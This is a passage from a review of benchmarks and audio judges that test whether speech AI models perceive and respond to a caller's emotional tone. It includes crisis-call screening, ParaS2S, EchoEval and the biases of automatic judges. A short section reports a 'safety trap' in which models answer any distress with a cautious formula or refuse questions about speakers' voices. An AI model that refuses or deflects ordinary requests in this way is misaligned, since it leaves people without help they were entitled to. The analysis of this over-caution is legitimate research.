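| 50%, as in Deng and colleagues' test | 4,444 | 714 | 86% |
| 30%, as in Ma and colleagues' test | 2,667 | 1,000 | 73% |
| 5% | 444 | 1,357 | 25% |
| 1.25%, as among all Hangzhou calls | 111 | 1,411 | 7% |

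At the lowest rate, operators would receive about 13 false alarms for every high-risk caller found, and the system would still miss 14 of the 125. This could be acceptable for deciding whose call to answer first, but not for sending the police to someone's home. If information from the voice halved the false alarms without causing more misses, precision would double to about 14%. Neither macro-F1 nor accuracy on a balanced test shows whether audio would bring such an improvement.

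Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues (2019) tested software for detecting cardiac arrest on 108,607 emergency calls in Copenhagen, 918 of which involved cardiac arrest. The software detected 84% of these cases, compared with 73% for the human dispatchers, but only 21% of its alerts were correct.

Whether a high-risk rating is a false alarm also depends on what the system is supposed to predict. *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (2024) describes two hotline callers whom both a manual scale and a GPT model rated as high-risk. One later carried out a suicidal act and the other did not. As a prediction of suicidal acts, the second caller's rating was wrong, but she had expressed a strong wish to die, so an operator would have had good reason to give her extra attention.

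Correct alerts help only if someone acts on them. In a later randomised trial of the Copenhagen software, dispatchers who saw its alerts recognised 93% of cardiac arrests, compared with 91% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Language models can also recognise a crisis without responding properly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on written conversations with people in distress. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step that clinicians had specified for directing the person to help.

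## Whether spoken replies fit the speaker's tone

Recognising how a caller feels and answering her well are different abilities. A voice system that replies carefully to everyone can treat an upset caller well without detecting that she is upset. A system can also detect that she is upset and still say the wrong thing.

*EmoS* (2026), a framework for testing speech language models, divides emotional intelligence into four skills: perceiving emotions, understanding how they change over a conversation, using them in decisions, and managing them. The recognition benchmarks mostly test the first skill. Tests of replies also involve the other three, and their designers have to decide what a good reply would be.

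### What counts as a fitting reply

A speaker's voice can change what a system should say, how it should say it, or whether it should ask a question before acting, but often it should change none of these. The examples about stock and the president come from *ParaS2S*.

| Request | Voice | Fitting reply | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I need instructions on buying stock with my money." | A child's | Explains that a parent may have to open the account | Content |
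| "Where is my parcel?" | Tearful | Gives the same facts, more slowly and gently | Delivery |
| "Yes", when asked whether to cancel a flight | Slow and quiet, with rising pitch | Mentions the fee and asks whether to go ahead | The system asks before acting |
| "Who is the president of the US?" | Any | Gives the name | Nothing |

None of these replies mentions the speaker's emotion. Mentioning it is a separate choice that can easily go wrong. Even the best system in VocalAffectBench misidentified the emotion in more than half of the clips, so a voice agent that always stated its guess would usually be wrong on similar speech. A correct guess can also be unwelcome. For example, someone trying to stay composed on a call from the office may not want to hear that she sounds close to tears.

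Sympathy can also sound automatic. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), which did not study speech, found that models that relied on stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" consistently got lower ratings. The voice of the reply also matters. The instructions for writing test conversations in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) allow the assistant to mirror a user's happiness, but warn that an overly cheerful assistant might put off someone who is upset.

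A system can avoid some of these problems by acting on the cue without naming it. Telling the hesitant caller about the cancellation fee is less awkward than saying "You sound unsure about this", even if she had only paused to find her glasses.

### The same sentence in two tones

SD-Eval (2024), an early step towards testing replies, varied how the user spoke but scored only the text of the answer. The ParaS2S benchmark (November 2025) also scores how the answer sounds. Each of its synthetic test sentences comes in two contrasting voices that call for different replies.

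One of its example sentences is "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house", spoken happily or angrily. A language model wrote the candidate sentences and then checked them in three ways:

- Are the words neutral? The checking model judged whether the sentence was more likely in one tone than the other. "Wow! That's big news!" fails because it nearly always expresses surprise.
- Does each voice plausibly go with the words? People could be pleased or annoyed about a mall. A request for cervical cancer screening in a man's voice fails.
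- Should the voice change the reply? The model wrote a reply for each version and discarded the sentence if the two were similar. This removes the question about the president.

A speech synthesiser then produced both versions, and three annotators kept the clips with the right words and style. There are 300 sentences each for emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, plus 1,490 recordings from IEMOCAP and *Friends*. These recordings did not have to pass the check for neutral words, so a system that reads only a transcript is more likely to do well on them.

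A system might tell the happy speaker that a new mall sounds exciting, but apologize to the angry one and ask what worries them. On the benchmark's scale of 1 to 5, a cheerful reply would score about 5 for the happy speaker and 1 for the angry one. A system that gives both speakers the same reply would average about 3, so 3 is a rough baseline for ignoring the voice.

An automatic judge scored the whole benchmark. Ten people also rated how naturally each reply fitted, using a sample of 30 prompts per category, and the table shows their ratings. The transcript pipeline in the top row receives no information about tone, while the one in the bottom row receives the correct label along with the words.

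| System | Emotion | Sarcasm | IEMOCAP | *Friends* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript pipeline | 3.04 | 3.11 | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| GPT-4o voice mode | 3.83 | 3.08 | 3.86 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.95 | 3.13 | 3.71 | 3.58 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.38 | 2.91 | 2.23 | 2.27 |
| Kimi-Audio, fine-tuned | 4.22 | 4.13 | 4.21 | 3.41 |
| Kimi-Audio, fine-tuned, plus reinforcement learning | 4.51 | 4.42 | 4.34 | 3.86 |
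| Pipeline given the correct tone | 4.89 | 4.81 | 4.91 | 4.93 |

*ParaS2S* concludes that existing models do no better than a transcript pipeline. The sarcasm results fit this conclusion, since every untrained system scored close to 3 or below, but the emotion results don't. For sentences whose words revealed little about the speaker's emotion, raters scored GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.8 to 0.9 points higher than the pipeline, and the automatic judge scored them about half a point higher. A more pleasant voice could explain some of this difference, but it seems too large to dismiss.

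The bottom row suggests that writing a suitable reply is fairly easy once the system knows the tone. The benchmark's design partly guarantees this result, though, because it kept only sentences for which a text model wrote clearly different replies depending on which of the two styles it was told. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), however, found in *EchoMind* that models still made weak use of vocal cues for empathy in analyses that included ideal recognition of the cue.

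The benchmark has two other weaknesses. It excludes every request for which the voice shouldn't matter, so it can't detect a system that reacts to emotion when it should simply answer the question. Some of its expected replies are also questionable. In one example, someone asks for help choosing gym clothes, and the agent recommends sports bras and leggings to a female voice but tank tops and shorts to a male one. The scoring guide treats recommendations for the wrong gender as a serious error, but a woman with a low voice would probably prefer an agent that asked her gender instead of guessing it.

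### Training a model to give fitting replies

*ParaS2S* also trained Kimi-Audio, first fine-tuning it on up to 100 hours of paired requests and suitable spoken replies. The automatic judge was too slow to use during reinforcement learning, so *ParaS2S* then trained a second model to predict the judge's score for any pair of request and reply.

For each request in the last stage, Kimi-Audio produces eight replies and the scoring model rates them. The training signal for a reply is

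advantage = (its score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight scores

Suppose one reply scores 5, six score 3 and one scores 1. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +2, 0 and −2. Training makes the best reply more likely and the worst less likely. If all eight replies ignore the tone and get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, so it needed fine-tuning first. Five hours of example replies were too few for reinforcement learning to help. With 20 hours of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, the final model did better than one fine-tuned on all 100 hours without reinforcement learning.

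Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's overall score from 3.96 to 4.38 in the automatic judge's ratings and from 4.00 to 4.30 in human ratings. The human ratings are better evidence because the model had trained on an imitation of the judge. The final model scored only 0.3 points above the transcript pipeline on *Friends*, compared with almost 1.5 on synthetic emotional speech. The words helped the pipeline more on the sitcom clips, so we can't attribute the whole difference to poor transfer from synthetic voices.

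Training on example replies can also make a model worse. After more than ten passes through the examples, the model began giving short answers even to people who had asked for details. The researchers limited fine-tuning to two passes and, during reinforcement learning, penalised the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This largely preserved its general abilities.

### Hesitant, urgent and hostile callers

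RW-Voice-EQ Bench (July 2026) covers situations closer to customer service. Ayllon and colleagues tested 15 speech-to-speech systems, ten that take audio directly and five pipelines, on 50 scenarios and collected 48,053 human ratings. Many scenarios involve an ambiguous tone, such as a hesitant "yes". Another 14 involve bad phone lines or hostile or urgent callers.

| Test | What raters judged | Highest score | Next |
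|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion Understanding | Whether the reply suits emotionally ambiguous speech | Inworld pipeline with GPT-4o, 3.36 | GPT-Realtime-2, 3.34 |
| Emotion Alignment | Whether the agent interprets an ambiguous tone correctly | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 3.76 | GPT-Realtime-2, 3.74 |
| Expressivity Robustness | Success on a bad line, reassuring urgent callers, satisfying hostile ones | Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, 4.02 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 3.89 |
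| Problem Redirection | Acting decisively for urgent callers, staying composed with hostile ones and returning to their problem | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 3.77 | Two Deepgram pipelines, 3.66 |
| Voice Naturalness | How natural the agent sounds in these difficult calls | Deepgram pipeline with GPT-4o Mini, 4.27 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 4.19 |

The meaning of some of these scores is unclear. The paper's summary of the tests lists the Emotion Understanding and Problem Redirection questions as yes-or-no, but an average of 3.36 or 3.77 is impossible if "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1. Ayllon and colleagues may have converted the answers to a five-point scale. If "no" counted as 1 and "yes" as 5, 3.36 would mean that 59% of the answers were "yes". Or the summary may be wrong, and the questions used a five-point scale. Either way, the order of the systems is more informative than the distance between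 their scores, and scores on different tests shouldn't be compared.

The results for Emotion Understanding are the most puzzling, because a pipeline, Inworld's, came first in a test about tone. Deepgram's pipeline came third with 3.28. Ayllon and colleagues say that the pipelines transcribe the speech "or otherwise process" it before the language model replies, so we can't rule out that Inworld's system passed on some description of the voice. But Deepgram's uses an ordinary speech-recognition model and scored nearly as well.

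The most likely explanation is that a system can do well on this test by being cautious. An agent that always mentions the fee and asks for confirmation before cancelling a flight will handle the hesitant "yes" correctly without detecting the hesitation. It would also question a caller who said "yes" at once and meant it. The paper describes no matching calls with a confident "yes", so this habit would not lower the agent's score. Adding such calls would make the test much more informative.

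Ayllon and colleagues acknowledge that the Emotion Understanding score doesn't show whether hearing the audio helps. They test that separately by comparing each system's results with audio and with a transcript. On nine naturalistic scenarios, four of the 15 systems did better with audio, one did equally well and ten did worse. On ten scripted scenarios, ten did better with audio and five did worse. Nine systems did better with audio on one set and worse on the other.

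These counts are weak evidence. If audio made no difference and each system's result were a coin toss, ten or more of the 15 would come out ahead about 15% of the time. Ayllon and colleagues do not report the pipelines' differences separately, which could have helped show how much of the variation is noise. A pipeline works from transcripts, so it should do about equally well in both conditions apart from transcription errors.

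GPT-Realtime-2 gained a small but consistent 0.17 points from the audio on both sets. It had the lowest score for naming emotions in VocalAffectBench, so if the gain is real, a model that is poor at labelling emotions can still make some use of the voice. The three Gemini systems gained almost nothing on either set, but one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, led the Emotion Alignment test. This was probably because it responded sensibly to the words and the situation, since it would apparently have done about as well with a transcript.

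For urgent callers, raters judged both whether the agent reassured them and whether it acted decisively. These goals can conflict when reassurance delays help. Ayllon and colleagues count reassurance towards Expressivity Robustness and decisiveness towards Problem Redirection, and average each with results from other kinds of call. A buyer therefore can't tell from the published leaders which system handles urgent callers best. The comparison of audio with transcripts also doesn't cover these calls, so a good score doesn't show that the agent recognised urgency in the voice.

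A system that ranks high among the 15 can still fail seriously. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tested GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni in three situations where a mistake would matter. All four acted on what people said rather than how they sounded, and ended calls with crying callers who insisted that nothing was wrong. Telling the systems to pay attention to how the person spoke helped only partly and inconsistently. This study doesn't include GPT-Live or Gemini 3.8 Live either.

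### Pairs of replies and longer conversations

*S2S-Arena* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, ACL 2026) compares replies two at a time instead of scoring each one, which avoids having to decide what a score of 3 means. The benchmark has 1,243 speech samples covering more than 100 real-world tasks. Its four levels place increasing demands on how the system handles paralinguistic cues. It assesses both whether the system understood the request and whether it expressed the answer suitably.

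Jiang and colleagues tested ten systems in just over 1,000 pairwise comparisons. Commercial systems did substantially better than academic ones, especially when the paralinguistic demands were complex. Smaller differences are hard to establish with so few comparisons. Ten systems form 45 pairs, which leaves about 22 comparisons per pair if they are spread evenly. Two equally good systems would split those 15 to 7, or wider, about 13% of the time. A ranking can pool results across pairs, but pairwise comparisons still can't show whether the winning reply was good.

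Testing a single exchange also misses much of what makes a conversation go well or badly. *MULTI-Bench* (2025) found only minor differences between systems in everyday conversations over several turns, but larger ones when the conversation centred on emotion. Testing only everyday conversations may therefore hide differences between systems.

*HumDial-EIBench*, released in April 2026, uses dialogues in Chinese and English that people acted out from designed scenarios. In three of its four tasks, the model has to choose the correct sequence of the user's emotions over the conversation, reason about those emotions, or handle speech whose words conflict with the tone of voice. The designers changed the tasks on emotional change and reasoning from open-ended questions to multiple choice, which makes scoring more objective but moves those tasks away from testing replies. A model that correctly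 picks "calm, then worried, then angry" from a list might still reply badly to the speaker.

*SpeechEQ* (June 2026) takes its structure from EQ-i 2.0, a questionnaire used to assess emotional intelligence in people. It has 2,265 dialogues covering the questionnaire's 15 subscales, and the model has to respond over several turns. The subscales include empathy and impulse control, but also independence and self-regard, and it isn't obvious what a high score on the last two would mean for a voice agent.

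Models that took audio directly did better than pipelines on *SpeechEQ*, but not on the Emotion Understanding test. *SpeechEQ* finds that current models still rely on the words as a shortcut, lose track of earlier parts of the conversation, and fall into a "safety trap", which it attributes to alignment, the training that makes a model's behaviour safe and acceptable.

Safety training could plausibly harm emotional replies. It may teach a model to answer any sign of distress with a cautious formula, so that a caller who is tearful about a missed train gets a helpline number instead of the time of the next one. It may also discourage the model from saying anything about a person's voice. GPT-4o's audio version, for example, refused many questions about speakers' characteristics in CP-Bench and HPSU. Outside speech, *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* found that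 models tended to overestimate the risk to a person when the signals were contradictory. It notes that this is useful for safety in general but a problem when someone needs an accurate judgement of severity.

The strongest test of this explanation would compare the same model before and after safety training. Without that comparison, a formulaic reply could equally come from a model that did not understand the caller. The crisis calls show that the caution also has benefits, so removing it could do more harm than a few stilted replies. It would be better to teach models to distinguish a caller who has missed a train from one who is suicidal.

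### Better recognition without better replies

EchoEval (October 2026) scores recognition and reply on the same recordings, so its results can show how closely the two are related. The benchmark comes from *EchoChat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which also presents the team's own model. It has about 1,000 recordings by 20 professional actors, in five types: emotions the speaker only implies, neutral words in an emotional voice, intense emotions, words and voice that conflict, and emotions that change partway through.

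The model first describes the speaker's emotion, its intensity and how they spoke (perception). It then infers what the speaker needs and how to provide it (reasoning), and finally replies. A language model scores each stage out of 10. Half the points for the reply are for its content and half for how it sounds. The table shows some of the 13 models.

| Model | Perception | Reasoning | Reply: content (of 5) | Reply: sound (of 5) | Reply: total |
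|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 2.80 | 1.80 | 2.15 | 3.22 | 5.37 |
| OpenS2S | 2.86 | 3.77 | 3.85 | 3.82 | 7.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 4.68 | 2.60 | 3.37 | 3.89 | 7.26 |
| Kimi-Audio | 6.67 | 3.70 | 3.45 | 3.42 | 6.87 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.84 | 5.48 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 8.80 |
| EchoChat | 8.23 | 8.43 | 4.61 | 4.65 | 9.26 |

Across 13 models, perception scores correlate at about 0.64 with scores for the content of the reply, so models that recognise more tend to answer better. An exception is OpenS2S, a model built for empathetic conversation, which scored less than half as high as Kimi-Audio for perception but higher for its replies. It may have learned a kind manner that suits many upset speakers. It may also be bad at writing the description that the perception score requires.

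The reply scores would be more useful if they were broken down by type of recording, like the perception scores. A warm reply to neutral words spoken in a sad voice would be good evidence that the model used the voice, but the overall average combines recordings with neutral words and recordings whose words suggest the emotion.

The training experiments provide better evidence that a model's skill at recognizing emotion can differ from its skill at replying to it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on example answers. In a second version, they also rewarded the model for directing more of its attention to the audio while it described the speaker. The share of its attention on the audio rose from 1.42% to 3.35%, and its accuracy at naming the emotion rose from 65% to 77%.

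They then added reinforcement learning. The reward for the model's reasoning has three parts:

reward = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂g₁ + α₃s₃g₁g₂

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are scores from 0 to 1 for perceiving the emotion, inferring the need and choosing how to help, and the α values are weights that add up to 1. The gate g₁ is 1 if the perception score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and g₂ does the same for the inferred need. Suppose the weights are equal, the threshold is 0.6, and a model scores 0.4 for perception but 0.9 for the other two. The gates reduce its reward from 0.73 to 0.13, so a model that misreads the speaker gets a low reward even if its plan is plausible. A separate reward covers the content of the spoken reply and whether its tone suits the user.

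| Training | Perception | Reasoning | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 4.88 | 5.46 | 7.96 |
| Example answers, with more attention to the audio | 6.81 | 6.75 | 8.64 |
| The same, plus rewards for perception and reasoning | 8.20 | 8.44 | 8.49 |
| The same, plus a reward for the reply | 7.87 | 7.30 | 9.23 |
| The same, plus all of these rewards | 8.23 | 8.43 | 9.26 |

Rewarding perception and reasoning raised those scores considerably, but the replies scored slightly lower than before. Rewarding the replies raised their score by 0.59 points and the perception score by about a point. Apparently, a model learns to recognise the speaker's tone when it is trained to match its replies to that tone, but learning to describe the tone doesn't necessarily teach it to reply appropriately. However, the step that made the model attend more to the audio improved both perception and replies,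 so better perception may improve replies when the model's perception is initially poor.

EchoChat has a large lead in perception and reasoning partly because the same researchers designed its training and the test around the same stages. Its lead over the best competitor was smaller in their human evaluation, where three people rated 20 conversations per model for how well the replies helped the user. EchoChat scored 4.9 out of 5, Qwen3-Omni 4.5 and the original Kimi-Audio 3.4.

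## Human raters and audio judges

A spoken reply to an upset caller has no single right version, so a program can't mark it against a correct answer, as it can with a factual question. A transcript also leaves out how the system said it. People can hear the delivery, but their ratings are slow to collect and they often disagree. Many researchers therefore use an audio judge, a speech language model that scores recordings in place of human raters. The judge may share the weakness under test, and if it doesn't use the information in a voice, it can't detect when another model also fails to use it.

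Suppose a caller close to tears says, "I need to cancel my flight. My dad's in hospital." The table gives three possible replies with invented scores out of 5.

| Words of the reply | Voice of the reply | Text model reading the transcript | People listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry, that must be really hard. I've cancelled it." | Bright and cheerful | 5 | 2 |
| "I'm so sorry, that must be really hard. I've cancelled it." | Quiet and warm | 5 | 5 |
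| "I've cancelled it." | Quiet and warm | 3 | 4 |

The text model can't distinguish between the first two replies, and it ranks the cheerful condolence above the plain reply that listeners prefer. A system trained on its scores would learn which sympathetic words to use but not how to say them.

An audio judge could catch the mistake, but it might also make things worse. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) played five audio judges and human listeners the same sentences read by the same speakers in a neutral and a happy voice, and asked which clip was better. Counting ties as half, the judges chose the happy clip 53% of the time on average, and the human listeners 41%. The question was about speech quality, not whether the voice suited a situation, so this result is only suggestive. A judge given the hospital context might choose differently.

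### Four ways to score a reply

| Method | What the judge receives | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | A transcript | Cheap, and fairly good at judging content | No information about delivery |
| Audio judge, one clip | A recording and a scoring guide | Puts every reply on one scale | Can miss small differences |
| Audio judge, two clips | Two recordings, with the question of which is better | Needs no fixed idea of what a 3 means | Can favour one position or invent a difference |
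| Human panel | Recordings and written questions | Raters hear what a user would hear | Slow and expensive, and raters disagree |

An audio judge can give different results for the same clips depending on whether it scores them separately or compares them. In Huo and colleagues' study, one judge gave a clip and a louder copy identical scores when it scored them separately, but chose the louder copy when it compared the two.

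Human panels need careful design too. For RW-Voice-EQ Bench, Ayllon and colleagues had three people rate each clip, usually from 1 to 5. The raters wore headphones, didn't know which system they were hearing, and heard at most ten clips per session, with clips from different systems shuffled together. The researchers then corrected the scores for raters who were generally harsh or generous.

Whether three raters are enough depends on how far they agree. Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, had four people score the same recordings. When a model had to read a sentence in a specified style, two raters' scores correlated at about 0.60 on average. When the raters had to decide whether the style of a role-played conversation suited its context, the correlation was only 0.25. A standard formula, which treats raters as interchangeable,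 predicts how well the average of k raters would correlate with the average of another k:

reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here r is the correlation between two single raters. With three raters, the reliability of their average rating is 0.82 if r is 0.60, but 0.50 if r is 0.25. Ten raters would raise the 0.50 to 0.77. Judging whether a reply fits a caller's mood is probably closer to the role-play task, so three ratings are weak evidence about any one reply, but an average over hundreds of replies can be informative.

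Agreement also depends on who the raters are, so a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" means little without a description of them. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), Narayanan compared one text judge with two panels that had scored the same 1,600 written summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both panels' average scores were reliable, so the crowdworkers weren't simply careless.

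### Judges that know what to listen for

Ayllon and colleagues also tested whether seven speech language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT Audio 1.5 and Kimi-Audio, could replace their human raters. The models scored the output of speech synthesisers, which had to express an emotion, deliver a line sarcastically or change mood partway through a sentence.

For expressive speech, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.47 with people's scores. The measure appears to be Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, a judge and the raters would agree on which of two systems was better about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

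Some tests gave the judge an explicit clue in the text, such as an instruction to sound angry or a sentence whose emotion was obvious. Without those tests, the average correlation fell to 0.25, or agreement on about 58% of pairs. Ayllon and colleagues conclude that the judges are better at confirming a stated target than at hearing an unstated one.

Part of the fall may also be because some clips were harder to score. On the tests with clues, the synthesisers tended to either clearly succeed or clearly fail, which makes scoring easier for anyone. Human raters disagreed more about ambiguous clips, which limits how well any judge can match them. Even so, 0.25 is too low to justify replacing the raters.

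Chiang and colleagues got a much better result. On the specified-style task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores correlated with individual raters' scores at 0.64, slightly above the 0.60 between two raters. On the role-plays, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.25. GPT-4o's audio version reached only 0.36 on the first task, so the result depends heavily on which model is the judge. The comparison with human raters somewhat favours Gemini, because each of its scores combined five answers while each person rated a clip once. Gemini also did best on the task for which it received the requested style in writing, which fits Ayllon and colleagues' explanation.

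Neither study shows that a judge can score a reply to an emotional caller, because the judges assessed how a voice sounded without first having to work out another speaker's mood. Ayllon and colleagues leave the judging of dialogue replies to future research.

### Comparing two recordings

*ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa et al., 2026) tested judges on 5,175 pairs of recordings from existing collections of human speech. The judge had to say which clip better matched a description, or call a tie. The pairs covered speaking style, rate, emphasis on a given word, age and gender. In nearly half of them, both clips fitted the description or neither did, so "tie" was correct.

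The table gives percentage accuracy. The last two columns average the four dimensions that include ties, so they exclude rate. Guessing among three answers would give 33%.

| Judge | All five dimensions | One clip is better | Tie is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.2 | 83.5 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.5 | 80.9 | 29.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.2 | 63.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 46.4 | 67.5 | 10.3 |
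| Qwen2.5-Omni | 44.0 | 49.3 | 30.2 |
| SpeechJudge | 33.8 | 58.1 | 3.0 |

On average, the five judges were 32 percentage points behind people. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 18 points behind, and nearly all of that gap came from ties, where it usually picked a winner anyway. When one clip was better, it was almost as accurate as people. A judge like this is worst at comparing systems of similar quality, which is often what a developer needs it for.

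Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, had the same problem on a different task. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), Huo, Mehta and colleagues asked native Japanese listeners and Gemini to compare pairs of synthetic Japanese clips on qualities such as emotion and timing. The listeners called a tie in 55.1% of these judgements, and Gemini did so in 19.8%.

Jeon and colleagues also argue that judges rely on the words when assessing style. Gemini was right on 83.8% of the style pairs in which both clips had the same words, but on only 36.6% when the words differed, while people scored about 86% and 85%. Ties probably explain most of Gemini's drop. SpeechJudge recognised only 1.7% of the ties in style, yet scored 65.6% on the pairs with the same words, which would be impossible if many of those pairs were ties. Most of the ties must therefore be among the pairs with different words, where they would lower any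 judge's score whether or not the words influenced it.

*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares replies in pairs to make scoring less subjective. The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 1,001 spoken requests in matching Chinese and English versions. Some ask the system to read a sentence in a particular manner or change manner partway through. Others come from a speaker whose tone should affect the reply. Gemini 3 Pro compares the audio of each system's reply with that of a fixed comparison system, in random order, and picks a winner or declares a tie. A win earns one point and a tie half a point.

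Gemini also receives a written description of the requested manner or the user's tone. This helps it score the reply, but the benchmark therefore doesn't test whether the judge could have heard the user's tone without the description.

To check the judge, Liu and colleagues had people compare 416 of the pairs. The rankings based on people's choices and on Gemini's correlated at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. Spearman's correlation for n systems is

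ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. With five systems, swapping two neighbours makes Σd² equal to 2 and ρ equal to 0.90. So Gemini and the human judges agreed on the whole English order and differed over one neighbouring pair in Chinese. Two random orders of five would match at least as well as the Chinese ones about 4% of the time.

This is decent evidence that Gemini can rank these five systems, but it doesn't show how often Gemini was right about a single pair. Most of the systems were also far apart, with overall English scores of 65, 49, 31, 16 and 14, so a judge could make many mistakes and still get the order right. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found both strong rankings and weak individual judgements. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking of 13 systems correlated at 0.91 with people's, while GPT-4o's audio version, with a basic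 prompt, was no better than chance at telling which of two clips was faster.

Liu and colleagues also examined failures by hand. Gemini's audio model failed on 67 of 190 Chinese requests that called for a reply suited to the speaker, and 43% of those failures came from overlooking the speaker's tone. For example, when a speaker sarcastically called someone's handiwork "perfect", the model replied as if the praise were sincere.

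### Can a judge tell which reply fits the speaker?

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, which tests the judges themselves. A judge hears a sentence spoken in one of two tones and chooses between two replies, one written for each tone. The words are the same in either tone, so a judge that uses only the words will be right half the time.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 55%, or 65% when prompted to attend to emotion. When it heard both versions of the sentence and had to match each with a reply, it scored 91%. It could evidently hear the difference, but often failed to use it when it heard only one version, which is all a judge normally hears. The task was hard for people too. Seven students scored between 54% and 72%, so many of the "correct" replies may not have been clearly better.

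A second task gives stronger evidence against the judges. In a longer conversation, the assistant fails twice, and the user becomes frustrated after one of the failures. The right reply addresses the failure that caused the frustration. Listeners were right 88–94% of the time, but no judge exceeded 55%.

One remedy, used in *ParaS2S*, is to give a text model the label for the user's tone and a description of how the reply sounds, and have it score the reply. Its scores correlated substantially better with people's than those of audio judges, which often neglected the vocal cues or invented them. However, the quality of the descriptions limits how well the text model can judge.

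### Checks before using an automatic score

An audio judge can still be useful if its users test it on the kind of reply they want to score. The evidence supports several checks:

- Play the judge the same reply in a suitable and an unsuitable voice, then give it the transcript alone. If its scores hardly change, it is scoring the words.
- Make all the clips equally loud and trim the silence at each end. Huo and colleagues' five judges preferred the louder of two otherwise identical clips 58% of the time, counting ties as half.
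- Play each pair in both orders, and include pairs with no real difference. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, found that one version of Qwen3-Omni always chose the same position, whatever the clips contained. Random ordering would have hidden this as a score of 50%.
- If the prompt supplies an emotion label, try a wrong one. Gemini 3 Flash named the emotion in 47% of Park and colleagues' clips from the audio alone, but in only 10% when the prompt also included a description with the wrong label.
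- Have people score a sample of the same replies. Report how well the judge agrees with them on individual replies, how well they agree with one another, and who they are.

The human sample can also improve the judge. *SpeechCritic* used about 300 comparisons by listeners to identify informative acoustic measurements, then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro hints based on them. Gemini's macro-F1 on the separate qualities rose from 42.3 to 48.5, still far below the 78.8 of a typical listener on the panel.

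A judge that passes these checks for one purpose isn't necessarily suitable for others. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges and people agreed more on rankings than on absolute scores. A judge might therefore be good enough to pick the better of two systems, but a score of 4.2 from it doesn't mean that a human panel would also give 4.2.

Some tests can avoid judges. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) checks which action a voice agent takes, then gives the same system the exact transcript and compares the results. For the slow "yes" about the flight, a program could record whether the agent cancels at once or asks first, and whether it does the same when it only reads the word, but not whether it asks kindly.

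## An experiment that measures perception and behaviour on the same clips

If a model answers a frustrated user the same way it answers a calm one, that is reassuring only if it detected the frustration. If it didn't, the result doesn't show how a later version trained to recognise tone would behave. Luo and colleagues therefore measured perception and accuracy together in their November 2026 study.

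### Four versions of each task

The experiment used 100 tasks from each of four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500 has maths problems. IFEval has writing requests with rules that a program can check, such as using only lowercase letters.

A text model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, turned each task into a script for reading aloud. It then wrote a second script in which the user sounds exasperated. The second script for one maths problem began "Seriously, can you just actually read this carefully". Each second script had to keep every number, option and formatting rule, and could not add insults, threats or deadlines.

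If a rewrite dropped some information, the frustrated version would be harder for reasons unrelated to frustration. The same text model therefore compared the two scripts for each task and rejected 47 of the 400 pairs, including some in which the rewrite mentioned the answer options without reading them out. Three reviewers checked the remaining 353 pairs and had five rewrites revised.

A commercial speech synthesiser, Doubao TTS 2.0, then read both scripts in a calm voice and in a frustrated one. All clips for a given task use the same speaker, from a pool of 55. This produced 1,412 clips, averaging about 43 seconds each, which were released as VoxAFFECT.

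| | Neutral voice | Frustrated voice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | No frustration | Frustration in the voice only |
| Frustrated words | Frustration in the words only | Frustration in both |

### Perception, accuracy and the four outcomes

Each model heard every clip twice, in separate calls. In one it did the task. In the other it answered the tone question.

Let p(w, v) be the percentage of clips that a model labels "frustrated", where w stands for the words and v for the voice, and each is 0 for neutral or 1 for frustrated. The model's sensitivity to the voice is the average increase in that percentage when only the voice changes:

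voice sensitivity = ½ {[p(0,1) − p(0,0)] + [p(1,1) − p(1,0)]}

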